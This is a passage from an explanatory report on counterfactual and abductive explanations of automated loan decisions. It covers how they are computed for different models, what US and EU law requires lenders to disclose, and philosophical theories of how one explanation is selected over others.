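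The timing results show more clearly when a second counterfactual is useful. On the semi-aligned timetables, most participants picked the counterfactual that suited the student and finished sooner than they did with reason codes. On the misaligned timetables, both counterfactuals took three semesters, and having two didn't help. Participants tended to follow one anyway, and some said they felt they had no choice. With reason codes, they more often worked out a faster plan of their own by skipping an important skill whose courses came too late and taking more courses in the other skills.

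About three-quarters of participants nevertheless preferred the counterfactuals, whether they saw one or two, because they found them more specific. So people's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it helps them. The same caution applies to studies of GAM Coach, a program that lets people adjust a set of counterfactuals to their own limits and preferences. Upadhyay and colleagues report that people in those studies liked the personalised plans better than the default ones, but that the studies relied on subjective measures.

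These experiments used invented students and a very simple model, and the participants weren't planning their own lives. Real applicants would know more about their circumstances and might be less willing to follow unsuitable advice. They might also have more at stake in being accepted at all, the outcome for which the two counterfactuals gave the best results.

The poor result on misaligned timetables also depends on which two counterfactuals participants saw. In the first experiment, each student had seven combinations of courses that would lead to acceptance, and on the misaligned timetables only one combination took two semesters. Anyone who saw that combination could have recognised its advantage from the timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues showed only two counterfactuals in the third experiment because companies don't want to reveal their models, and a large enough set would let people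 reconstruct the decision rule.

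## Can all the counterfactuals be given, and what would they tell?

A lender willing to reveal its rule could give our applicant every counterfactual. The three minimal ones would be enough: {a,b} (higher income, lower debt), {a,c} (higher income, longer in the job) and {g} (under 50). If she knew all three, and knew that there were no others, she couldn't mistake one of them for the only reason she was refused or the only way to get the loan. She could also work out which facts about her had been enough to get her refused, which no counterfactual states.

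### What was enough for the refusal

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a person's actual values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. Our applicant's refusal has two. The model refuses everyone who is 50 or over and lacks the higher income, regardless of debt and time in the job. It also refuses everyone who is 50 or over with high debt and a short time in the job, regardless of income. The first explanation fixes the values of the features {a,g}, and the second fixes those of {b,c,g}.

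Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that all the abductive explanations can be derived from all the minimal change sets, and vice versa. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the minimal change sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every one of them and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed.

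To see why, suppose we fix some of the applicant's values. This guarantees the refusal only if no change to the remaining features could get her approved, so we have to fix at least one feature from every minimal change set. {g} contains only age, so we have to fix age. To cover {a,b} and {a,c}, we can fix either a alone or both b and c. Together with age, that gives {a,g} and {b,c,g}. Applying the same rule to these two sets gives back {g}, {a,b} and {a,c}.

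Age is in both abductive explanations, so no set of facts about her guaranteed the refusal without including her age. She couldn't have guessed this from {a,b}. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. Income appears in two of the three minimal change sets, yet {b,c,g} guarantees the refusal at any income.

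The calculation needs all the counterfactuals. If we used only {a,b} and {a,c}, we would get {a} and {b,c}, and conclude that the model refuses everyone without the higher income. That is false, because it approves people under 50.

A complete family of counterfactuals also shows which features were irrelevant to the decision. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some minimal change set.

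Suppose the lender's form also asks for a postcode, and no minimal change set includes it. Then the postcode wasn't part of any guarantee of the refusal either, and an applicant who suspected it was could drop that complaint. A selection of counterfactuals can't reassure her of this, because it might leave out one that changes the postcode. Even with the full set, the model might still rely on something closely related to where she lives.

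Sometimes the useful information is a pattern across many counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one image of a 6, they found every pixel that could flip the decision if changed alone, and many of these pixels lay along the edges. The program that made the fakes sometimes leaves grey pixels there, and the classifier relied on them. A single counterfactual would have shown only one pixel, which would have meant little.

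### How long the list can get

Suppose another lender has 20 yes/no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 10, and an applicant meets none. Any ten conditions form a minimal change set, so the number of minimal change sets is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

All of these counterfactuals change ten features, so they can't be ranked by the number of features changed. Reading them at one per second would take more than 51 hours. No model with 20 features can produce a longer list, by Sperner's theorem, a 1928 result about families of sets in which none contains another. An applicant who already met seven of the conditions would need any three of the other 13, which gives only 286 minimal change sets.

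With continuous features, the number of counterfactuals is infinite. The applicant who is 10 short with the lender that adds income and savings has infinitely many, but only two minimal change sets, {income} and {savings}. A list of change sets doesn't include how much each feature must change.

Real models often produce much shorter lists. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal change set for decisions by boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Across six datasets, the average number per decision ranged from 2 for a set of lending records to about 67 for German credit records. Finding them and all the abductive explanations took 0.1 to 17 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. A lender with a model like these could easily compute the complete list, but few applicants would read 67 entries.

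Even a list restricted to the closest counterfactuals can be long. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tried to find, for each of 3,755 decisions by boosted trees, every counterfactual that tied for the fewest changed features. To keep the number finite, they treated values that the model never distinguishes as one value. The search hit its five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the others it found between 1 and 17,697 counterfactuals, with a median of 19. Some of these change the same feature to different values, so they don't all give different reasons. Still, a lender that reports "the" counterfactual with the fewest changes has usually chosen one of several that tied.

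### Which models allow a complete list

Decision trees are the easiest case. A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Our lender's rule could take this form:

1. Is the applicant under 50? If so, approve.
2. If not, does she have the higher income? If not, refuse.
3. If so, does she have lower debt? If so, approve.
4. If not, has she been longer in the job? If so, approve, and otherwise refuse.

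Three paths through the tree end in approval. For each path, we write down the answers that differ from our applicant's, which gives {g}, {a,b} and {a,c}. In a larger tree, some sets would contain others, and we would remove the larger ones. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that this procedure finds every minimal change set in time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree.

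The method was tested on decision trees for 90 datasets, with detailed results given for 12. In those 12, the median number of minimal change sets per decision ranged from 13 to 201, and the maximum was 470. There were far more abductive explanations, with over 10²⁵ for one decision about a person in the Adult census data.

The procedure doesn't help the lender with 20 conditions. Each minimal change set needs its own path to approval, so a tree for that rule would have at least 184,756 such paths. Listing them would be fast relative to the size of the tree, but the tree would be very large.

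Our lender's model is monotonic, meaning that improving a feature never makes the decision worse. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a quick way to find one minimal change set for any such model. In the loan example, the method starts from an imaginary applicant with all four advantages, removes them one at a time, and restores any whose removal brings back the refusal. If it removes them in the order a, b, c, g, it restores only g, so the change set is {g}. In the reverse order, it restores b and a, so the change set is {a,b}.

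To find the others, the program uses a solver, which searches for combinations that meet a list of logical conditions. Suppose it has found {g} and {a,b}. The search could continue like this:

1. The solver proposes changing b and c, a combination that contains neither known change set. The model still refuses, so the unchanged features {a,g} are an abductive explanation. Every later proposal must change a or g.
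2. The solver proposes a and c. The model approves, so {a,c} is a new change set.
3. The solver proposes a alone. The model refuses, which makes {b,c,g} the other abductive explanation.
4. No combination is left to propose, so both lists are complete.

The search for diverse counterfactuals described earlier could stop without finding {a,c}, and the applicant could not have known. When this search ends, the list is guaranteed to be complete, but the search can take exponentially long. Marques-Silva and colleagues found it efficient in their tests, but they proved that no method is likely to be fast for every monotonic model.

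Much less is known about other models. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, surveyed the results and found none on listing all counterfactuals for neural networks or for ensembles, which combine several models. For these models, even finding one closest counterfactual is hard in the worst case. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best solution of Wachter and colleagues' formula for simple neural networks with yes/no inputs. They stressed that this result concerns worst cases, and that approximate searches often give useful explanations.

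A model that looks simple can still be hard to explain. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), minimal change sets are easy to find for decision trees but hard to find for decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) presents a method that lists the abductive explanations with only a short wait for each. The rule about 10 of 20 conditions is linear, so each explanation could be found quickly, but the full list would have 167,960 entries.

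### Summarising the list by counting

One way to summarize a long list of explanations is to count how often each feature appears. Audemard and colleagues call the share of explanations that include a feature its explanatory importance. One image in their tests had 19,115,685 abductive explanations, but only 94 pixels appeared in any of them, and six appeared in all. A heat map of those pixels is much easier to read than the full list.

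For our applicant, though, the result depends on which list we count:

| Feature | Share of minimal change sets | Share of abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Debt | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Time in the job | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Age | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Income comes first in one column and age in the other, although each list can be worked out from the other. A lender that preferred to talk about income could therefore publish the column with income first and still say that it had considered every counterfactual.

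### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Amgoud and Cooper suggest a different way to compress the set of counterfactuals. Most counterfactuals are what they call sufficient reasons, which name new values that would change the decision. A necessary reason names current values whose loss would change the decision, so it can stand for many possible replacements.

Their classifier for outings shows the difference. The answers given earlier were for a friend who likes climbing, but the full classifier also covers friends who prefer reading or skiing:

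| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountains | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountains |

On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier chooses the mountains. Changing just one feature would alter this choice in any of four cases: hot weather, freezing weather, a friend who prefers reading, or a friend who prefers skiing. These reduce to two necessary reasons, "mild" and "climbing", because replacing either with any other value would change the choice.

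Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual. Global types explain a decision for every case that receives it, and local types explain it for one case. The last column gives the single-value reasons for the mild day with the climber.

| Type | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values shared by every case with this decision | none |
| Local necessary | Current values whose replacement always changes the decision, if the rest stays the same | mild; climbing |
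| Global sufficient | Values that rule out this decision in every case | hot; reading |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but using only values that are new to this case | hot; reading |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the decision in this case, if the rest stays the same | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

"Freezing" is only a credulous sufficient reason, because the classifier also chooses the mountains on a freezing day with a skier. This is also why the two necessary reasons don't combine. Replacing either "mild" or "climbing" alone changes the decision, but replacing both, with "freezing" and "skiing", leads back to the mountains. The ranking theorem discussed earlier covers credulous sufficient reasons.

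The shorter form omits whether the alternative is the beach or the cinema, and for some decisions it doesn't exist. For example, the classifier chooses the cinema on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. It would still choose the cinema if the day were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. No current value or pair of values is therefore a necessary reason, although hot weather would change the decision.

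Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is unavoidable. No method can always give an answer, use only current values, and ensure that every replacement changes the decision. Two of their other impossibility results matter for lenders:

- No method can always give an answer that uses only new values and rules out the old decision whatever else is true. Under the model that approves people with either a higher income or a smaller debt but refuses those with both, neither change rules out a refusal.
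- No method can always give a non-empty answer that uses only new values and is the same for everyone with the same decision. Under the rule about 10 of 20 conditions, a standard letter to refused applicants would fail, because any condition it named would be one that some of them already met.

Global and credulous sufficient reasons are the only kinds that exist for every decision, and a global one may be just a full description of some other case.

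Necessary reasons also shorten the list less than the outing example suggests. A yes/no value has only one possible replacement, so our applicant's three minimal change sets become three necessary reasons, and the list of 184,756 stays the same length. Exact amounts, by contrast, are rarely necessary reasons. An income of £30,000 is one only if every other income, including £30,001, would change the decision, so the lender would first have to sort incomes into a few bands. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because they are more concise. That may be true for someone who wants to understand a decision, but someone planning a new application needs to know which new values would work.

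### Describing whole regions

A counterfactual can also cover a whole region of cases. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) propose explanations that specify which features to change, their new values, and which features to keep unchanged. All other features can take any value without affecting the new decision.

For our applicant, {a,b} works whatever her age and time in the job, so it covers four complete applications. {a,c} also covers four, and {g} covers eight. These three regions overlap, and together they contain all eleven approved applications, so they describe the lender's entire rule.

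The features to keep matter more in other cases. The woman who moved to a better-paid job and was refused again had been told only what to change. She would also have learned from a description of the region that she needed to keep her length of employment.

To find a region, the program first finds a minimal change set and a counterfactual that uses it. It then goes through the unchanged features and frees each one that isn't needed to guarantee the new decision. On boosted trees, the explanations had on average about two features to change and eight to keep, and 58% of features were free. On small neural networks, they had about two to change and 21 to keep, and 17% of features were free. In 22% of the neural network cases, the region was just the original counterfactual. Choosing a counterfactual further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the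 share of single-counterfactual regions to 12%.

A letter with 21 things to keep the same would not be much easier to use than a list of counterfactuals. Some of those conditions may also be unnecessary in practice, because the guarantee must hold even for impossible combinations of values, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job.

These regions also specify the exact new value of each changed feature. For the lender that adds up income and savings, the program could report the single point where income is 70 and savings stay at 30. The inequality income + savings ≥ 100 describes every approved application, but it isn't a counterfactual.

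### What even the complete list leaves out

Our lender's rule can be written as a logical formula, the decision tree above, or the points system described earlier. All three make the same decision about every possible application, so they have the same counterfactuals, and nobody could tell from the complete list which one the lender uses. The program for monotonic models shows this especially clearly, because it only submits applications and reads the decisions, without examining how they are computed.

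An engineer who has to remove the effect of age needs to know where in the model it arises, though this matters little to an applicant who wants a loan. In the points system, the engineer could set the points for age to zero. In a neural network, the effect might depend on thousands of weights that also determine the effects of other features.

The list also omits the model's history. The counterfactuals would be the same whether the age rule came from patterns in the records of past borrowers or from a manager's instruction. A full account of how and why something happened, which the philosopher Peter Railton called an ideal explanatory text, would have to include both the computation and its origins.

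Even a complete list of minimal change sets can leave out facts about the model's decisions. For the model that refuses people with both a higher income and a smaller debt, the list for someone with neither contains {income} and {debt}, but it doesn't show that making both changes would lead to another refusal.

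## What does the law require when a decision has several reasons?

Few lenders would volunteer a complete list of counterfactuals, so what our applicant learns depends largely on what the law requires lenders to disclose. American credit law requires the main reasons for a refusal, while European Union law requires an intelligible account of how the decision was made.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

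The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires those reasons to be "specific" and to include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

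The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision, but need not list every reason.

The lender largely chooses how to identify the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

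These methods can disagree about our applicant. The lender's rule is equivalent to giving 2 points for a higher income, 1 for lower debt, 1 for a longer time in the job and 3 for being under 50, with 3 points needed for approval. She has no points, so her shortfall on each factor equals the average points for that factor. Suppose 60% of the people with exactly 3 points have a higher income and lower debt, 30% have a higher income and a longer time in the job, and 10% are under 50 with no other advantage. Suppose also that among all applicants, 50% have a higher income, 40% have lower debt, 50% have a longer time in the job, and 60% are under 50.

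| Factor | Shortfall against people who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Time in the job | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.3 | 1.8 |

A lender that named the two largest shortfalls would cite income and debt under the first method, and age and income under the second. Our lender could list all four factors, but a lender with 40 factors would have to leave most of them out. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

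Neither method checks which changes would flip the decision. Income has the largest shortfall in the first column, yet a higher income alone would not get her the loan. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A letter that listed income, debt, length of employment and age could comply without telling her that being under 50 would by itself have got her the loan.

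### Which guidance still stands

The CFPB applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. The first barred lenders from using complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In the second, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if the listed reasons weren't the real ones.

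The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in consumer cases, as the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), explains. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restates the duty for machine-learning models, but may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which had much the same content.

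The withdrawals have limited effect because the duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored, with no exception for models that are hard to interpret.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Our applicant would then see that the lender had used her age, but she wouldn't learn which changes to her data would have got her the loan.

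### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that it did.

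The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would give the same value. With this information, she could have worked out her own counterfactuals. The Court of Justice put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation. It held that a complex formula or a description of every step was not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and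 principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how.

The Court then came close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording permits counterfactuals but does not require them, and the Court left the judgement about CK's case to the Vienna court. The Court was similarly cautious in its press release, writing that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

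The ruling doesn't specify how many variations to describe or who should choose them. In practice the company chooses first, and a regulator or court can later find its explanation inadequate. A list of 184,756 counterfactuals would fail the requirement to be concise. But a letter that mentioned only {a,b} (higher income and lower debt) might fail too, because our applicant couldn't tell from it that the lender had used her age. According to the Court, the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, and she can hardly contest the use of her age if she doesn't know about it.

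A company can't avoid explaining a decision just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A judge could therefore look at every counterfactual even if the applicant receives only some of them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision that an organisation made using an AI system. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right also covers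 decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

"Main elements" is plural, so the drafters probably had more than one reason in mind, but the phrase is no more precise than "principal reasons". The organisation that made the decision writes the explanation, and the article doesn't prescribe a method for choosing what goes in it.

On a plain reading, this right, set out in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in the European Union's *Article 113* keeps that as the general starting date, and its exceptions don't include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published in July 2026, delayed many of the Act's rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that obligations for high-risk systems of the Annex III kind now apply from 2 December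 2027, but that delay covers only three sections of Chapter III.

A lender might still argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are themselves in the delayed part of Chapter III. Applicants could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have added the right to the exceptions if they had wanted to delay it.

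### The lender's choice

Principal reasons and counterfactuals have different legal histories, but Barocas and colleagues call both "feature-highlighting explanations" because they point out a few features and withhold the rest. Principal reasons justify a refusal by naming what counted most against the applicant, including things she can't change. Counterfactuals show her how to get a different result, but may leave out what counted most against her. Barocas and colleagues find no natural way to choose between the two, and note that people seldom realise there is a choice.

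"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" argues that both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions that often fail. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and each affects the rest of the application differently.

They also object to scaling features by their spread in a lender's data, because that spread doesn't reflect how hard each change would be for a particular person.

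Another assumption is that following the advice affects only the loan. An applicant who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job would be foolish to stay in the old one just to lengthen her employment record.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same, that every step in the recommended direction counts in the applicant's favour, and that there are only two possible outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while someone is following it. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to honour even if the model had changed. Loans also come with different interest rates, so someone who is told how to get a loan at a high rate may never learn how she could have got a cheaper one.

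To choose well for our applicant, the lender would need to know a lot about her. Whether she should look for better-paid work may depend on whether she is ill, has a new baby, cares for an elderly relative or plans to go back to college. If the lender collected all this to respect her autonomy, it would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally have no such duty.

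A lender that doesn't collect the information still has to choose which explanation to give, and it can choose one that serves its own interests, such as how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Even a well-meaning lender would be deciding for the applicant what she needs to know.

The paradox is weaker if the lender gives the applicant several counterfactuals and lets her choose, since she knows her own circumstances. Barocas and colleagues see promise in this and in tools that let people try out changes themselves, but they warn that either could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. Our lender's three minimal counterfactuals would reveal that much. Three or four counterfactuals for one applicant would reveal much less about a model with hundreds of features, although someone who collected many applicants' letters could learn more.

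Barocas and colleagues want the law, at a minimum, to make lenders disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest giving lenders a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests when they explain a decision, and studying what people do with explanations. Disclosing the method would help auditors, who need to know the selection rule to detect cherry-picking. It would help our applicant less, because she might learn that {a,b} was the closest counterfactual by the lender's measure but not what the other two were. A duty to act in her interests would forbid self-serving choices, but a lender that had to pick one counterfactual would still have to guess whether she would rather reapply or complain.

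### Can a lender leave out a protected characteristic?

None of these rules settles which of several minimal counterfactuals a lender must disclose, or whether the lender may leave out one that changes a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

The standard ECOA notice, reproduced in Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, lists race, sex and age among the characteristics on which lenders may not discriminate, though the CFPB notes that ECOA permits the use of age in certain credit scoring systems. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason and makes no exception for protected characteristics. So if a lender's software automatically removes every counterfactual that changes sex, as many programs do, the lender's letters could break this rule whenever sex was a principal reason.

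But under the commentary's methods, a characteristic can decide a case without being a principal reason. Suppose a model illegally gives men one extra point, half of all applicants are men, and a woman misses approval by one point. She is only half a point below average on sex. If she is two points below average on each of four other factors, the lender can list those four and leave out sex, even though she would have got the loan as a man. She could argue that any factor that changed the decision by itself must be a principal reason, but the commentary doesn't say so.

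Such evidence now matters more in the United States. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that Regulation B dropped the "effects test", which concerned lending rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group, on 21 July 2026. Applicants who rely on the regulation therefore have more need to show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's sex would be strong evidence of this.

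In the EU, Article 22(4) of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin and health. Age and sex are not among those categories, though discrimination laws may cover them. A European lender could tell our applicant that it had used her income, debt, length of employment and age, and that she would have got the loan with a higher income and lower debt. A court might well accept this explanation because it lists the data used and describes one variation that would have changed the result, even though she still wouldn't know that being under 50 would have been enough.

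## Is choosing one counterfactual only a matter of the asker's interests?

A lender that tells our applicant only about {a,b} (higher income and lower debt) could defend itself without mentioning the law, by pointing out that every explanation leaves something out. A mechanic who blames a breakdown on the fan belt doesn't also recount the engine's history, and a customer who wants to hear it can ask. The lender could say that it has likewise given the part of the truth that most applicants want.

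Many philosophers would accept the general point. They hold a pragmatic view of explanation, on which the asker's interests determine which of several true answers is the right one to give.

### Parts of one explanation

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it. A stone sinks in water because someone threw it in, because the earth attracts it, and because it is denser than water. People call any one of these "the cause", depending on what they are talking about, and Mill thought they chose capriciously.

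In the loan example, an abductive explanation is the closest match to Mill's whole cause, and the refusal has two. The applicant's age and income together guaranteed it, and so did the combination of her age, debt and time in the job. So even a lender unwilling to single out one condition would have to choose between the two explanations or give both.

Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. In his example, one person blames a car crash on a bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness, and a third on the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. They agree about what happened and differ only about which part matters for their purposes. In the same way, {a,b}, {a,c} (higher income and longer in the job) and {g} (under 50) are compatible pieces of information about one refusal.

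Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory, such as that a CIA agent's presence at a dignitary's death was pure coincidence. A lender could similarly tell an applicant that her postcode made no difference to the decision.

In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) counts a statement as explanatory to the extent that it helps someone answer questions about the ideal explanatory text, the full account mentioned earlier. Two statements together contain the information in both, with any overlap counted once.

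Railton admits that he has no full theory of this kind of information, but the loan example allows a rough measure. Suppose the applicant knows which four features the model uses and that none of the four advantages can count against her. Then {a,b} lets her identify four of the eleven applications that the lender would approve, and {g} lets her identify eight. Together, {a,b} and {a,c} let her identify six, while {a,b} and {g} let her identify ten. Some counterfactuals therefore reveal more of the text than others, regardless of anyone's interests. But Railton doesn't think people should always say as much as they can. Even someone who knew the entire text would fit the answer to the needs of the occasion.

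The asker's interests can select only among valid counterfactuals. A feature that appears in no minimal change set doesn't explain the refusal, however strongly the applicant suspects it. Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions faced a related objection. Critics argued that it lets anything explain anything, using the example of someone who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that context only narrows down the factors that are already relevant according to accepted science.

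### What the question selects

We can show which part of an explanation we want by asking why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would equally have helped explain a trip to one of the others, so it doesn't answer the question.

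"Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" doesn't narrow things down for our applicant, because all three minimal counterfactuals answer it. She needs a more specific contrast. The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that people who ask why something happened are comparing it with other cases, and that they select as the cause whatever makes the difference between them. The best change set for her then depends on whom she has in mind:

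| Approved applicant she compares herself with | Change set this favours |
|---|---|
| Aged 45, otherwise just like her | {g} |
| Over 50 and equally new to the job, but with a higher income and lower debt | {a,b} |
| Over 50 and equally in debt, but with a higher income and longer in the job | {a,c} |
| Aged 45, with a higher income and lower debt | {g} or {a,b} |

The last comparison doesn't settle the matter, and most real comparisons probably don't either, because two people usually differ in several ways at once. She may also not know anyone who got the loan.

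Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, argues that the beliefs and presuppositions of both the asker and the explainer determine a reference class. The answer implies a counterfactual, and people select the factor they think makes it true, given what they presuppose. If the applicant and the lender both take her age for granted, {a,b} and {a,c} remain. If they also take for granted that she is new to her job, only {a,b} remains. If she regards her finances and her job as fixed, the answer is {g}.

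People can take for granted what they most need to hear about. An applicant who believes that lenders never consider age will ask about her finances, and an answer fitted to that belief would leave it uncorrected. Lewis lists failing to correct a misinformed listener among the ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory.

Norms also affect which factors people pick out. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that people tend to select abnormal factors, meaning unusual or wrong ones. In one of their examples, a department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but tells professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist runs out. Most people say the professor caused the problem, although it would not have happened unless both had taken a pen.

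For our applicant, what is unusual and what is wrong can favour different counterfactuals. As before, we assume that 60% of applicants are under 50, 50% have a higher income, 40% have lower debt and 50% have been longer in the job. Being 50 or over is then the least common of her four disadvantages, which favours {g}. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge borrowers by age would also choose {g}, but a loan officer who thinks it wrong to run up debts would tend to choose {a,b}. The psychology predicts that each of them will find one answer natural, but it leaves open whose norms should determine what the applicant is told.

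Computer scientists usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation for the claim that people expect a selection of causes. As *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) summarises it, people generally want one or two causes, not the whole chain. They tend to prefer causes that are simple, recent or abnormal, and necessary causes over sufficient ones. Simplicity favours {g}, which changes only one feature. Necessity also favours {g}, because her age is the only feature that, if changed alone, would have changed the decision. Recency might favour {a,c} if she changed jobs last month.

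The same summary describes these preferences as biases, since people may choose an explanation that suits how they think over a more accurate one. The survey therefore gives a lender a good reason to keep its letter short, but a much weaker reason to include whatever applicants find most natural.

### Could one answer be best for everyone?

Some philosophers doubt that interests have to do all this work. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that most people have followed Mill in thinking that only a pragmatic answer is possible, and proposes a principled one based on a trade-off between abstraction and stability. Roughly, a good explanation leaves out detail but still holds when the circumstances vary. If we apply this to change sets, {g} does well on both counts. It mentions one feature where {a,b} mentions two, and it covers twice as many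 applications. (Taken further, a preference for explanations that hold widely suggests that a general pattern might explain the decision better than any single counterfactual.)

In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard take the pragmatic view but also suggest a default for explainers who don't know what the listener wants. They imagine a game in which the listener chooses one factor to change and scores a point if the change would have altered the outcome. The score is an average over the situations that might have arisen.

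In the loan example, if the four features are independent, the percentages above imply that switching age changes the decision for 65% of applicants, income for 28%, time in the job for 12% and debt for 10%. An explainer who knew nothing about the applicant's aims should therefore tell her about age. But the game allows only one change, so the explainer can't choose {a,b} or {a,c} as a whole, and the game doesn't account for whether she could make the change herself.

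These proposals show that there can be reasons to select one counterfactual over another apart from the asker's interests, but they don't always settle the choice. The applicant who is 10 short on income and savings combined could raise either figure by 10. Each option changes one feature and both are equally stable, so only her own circumstances can make one of them the better answer.

### When the lender does the selecting

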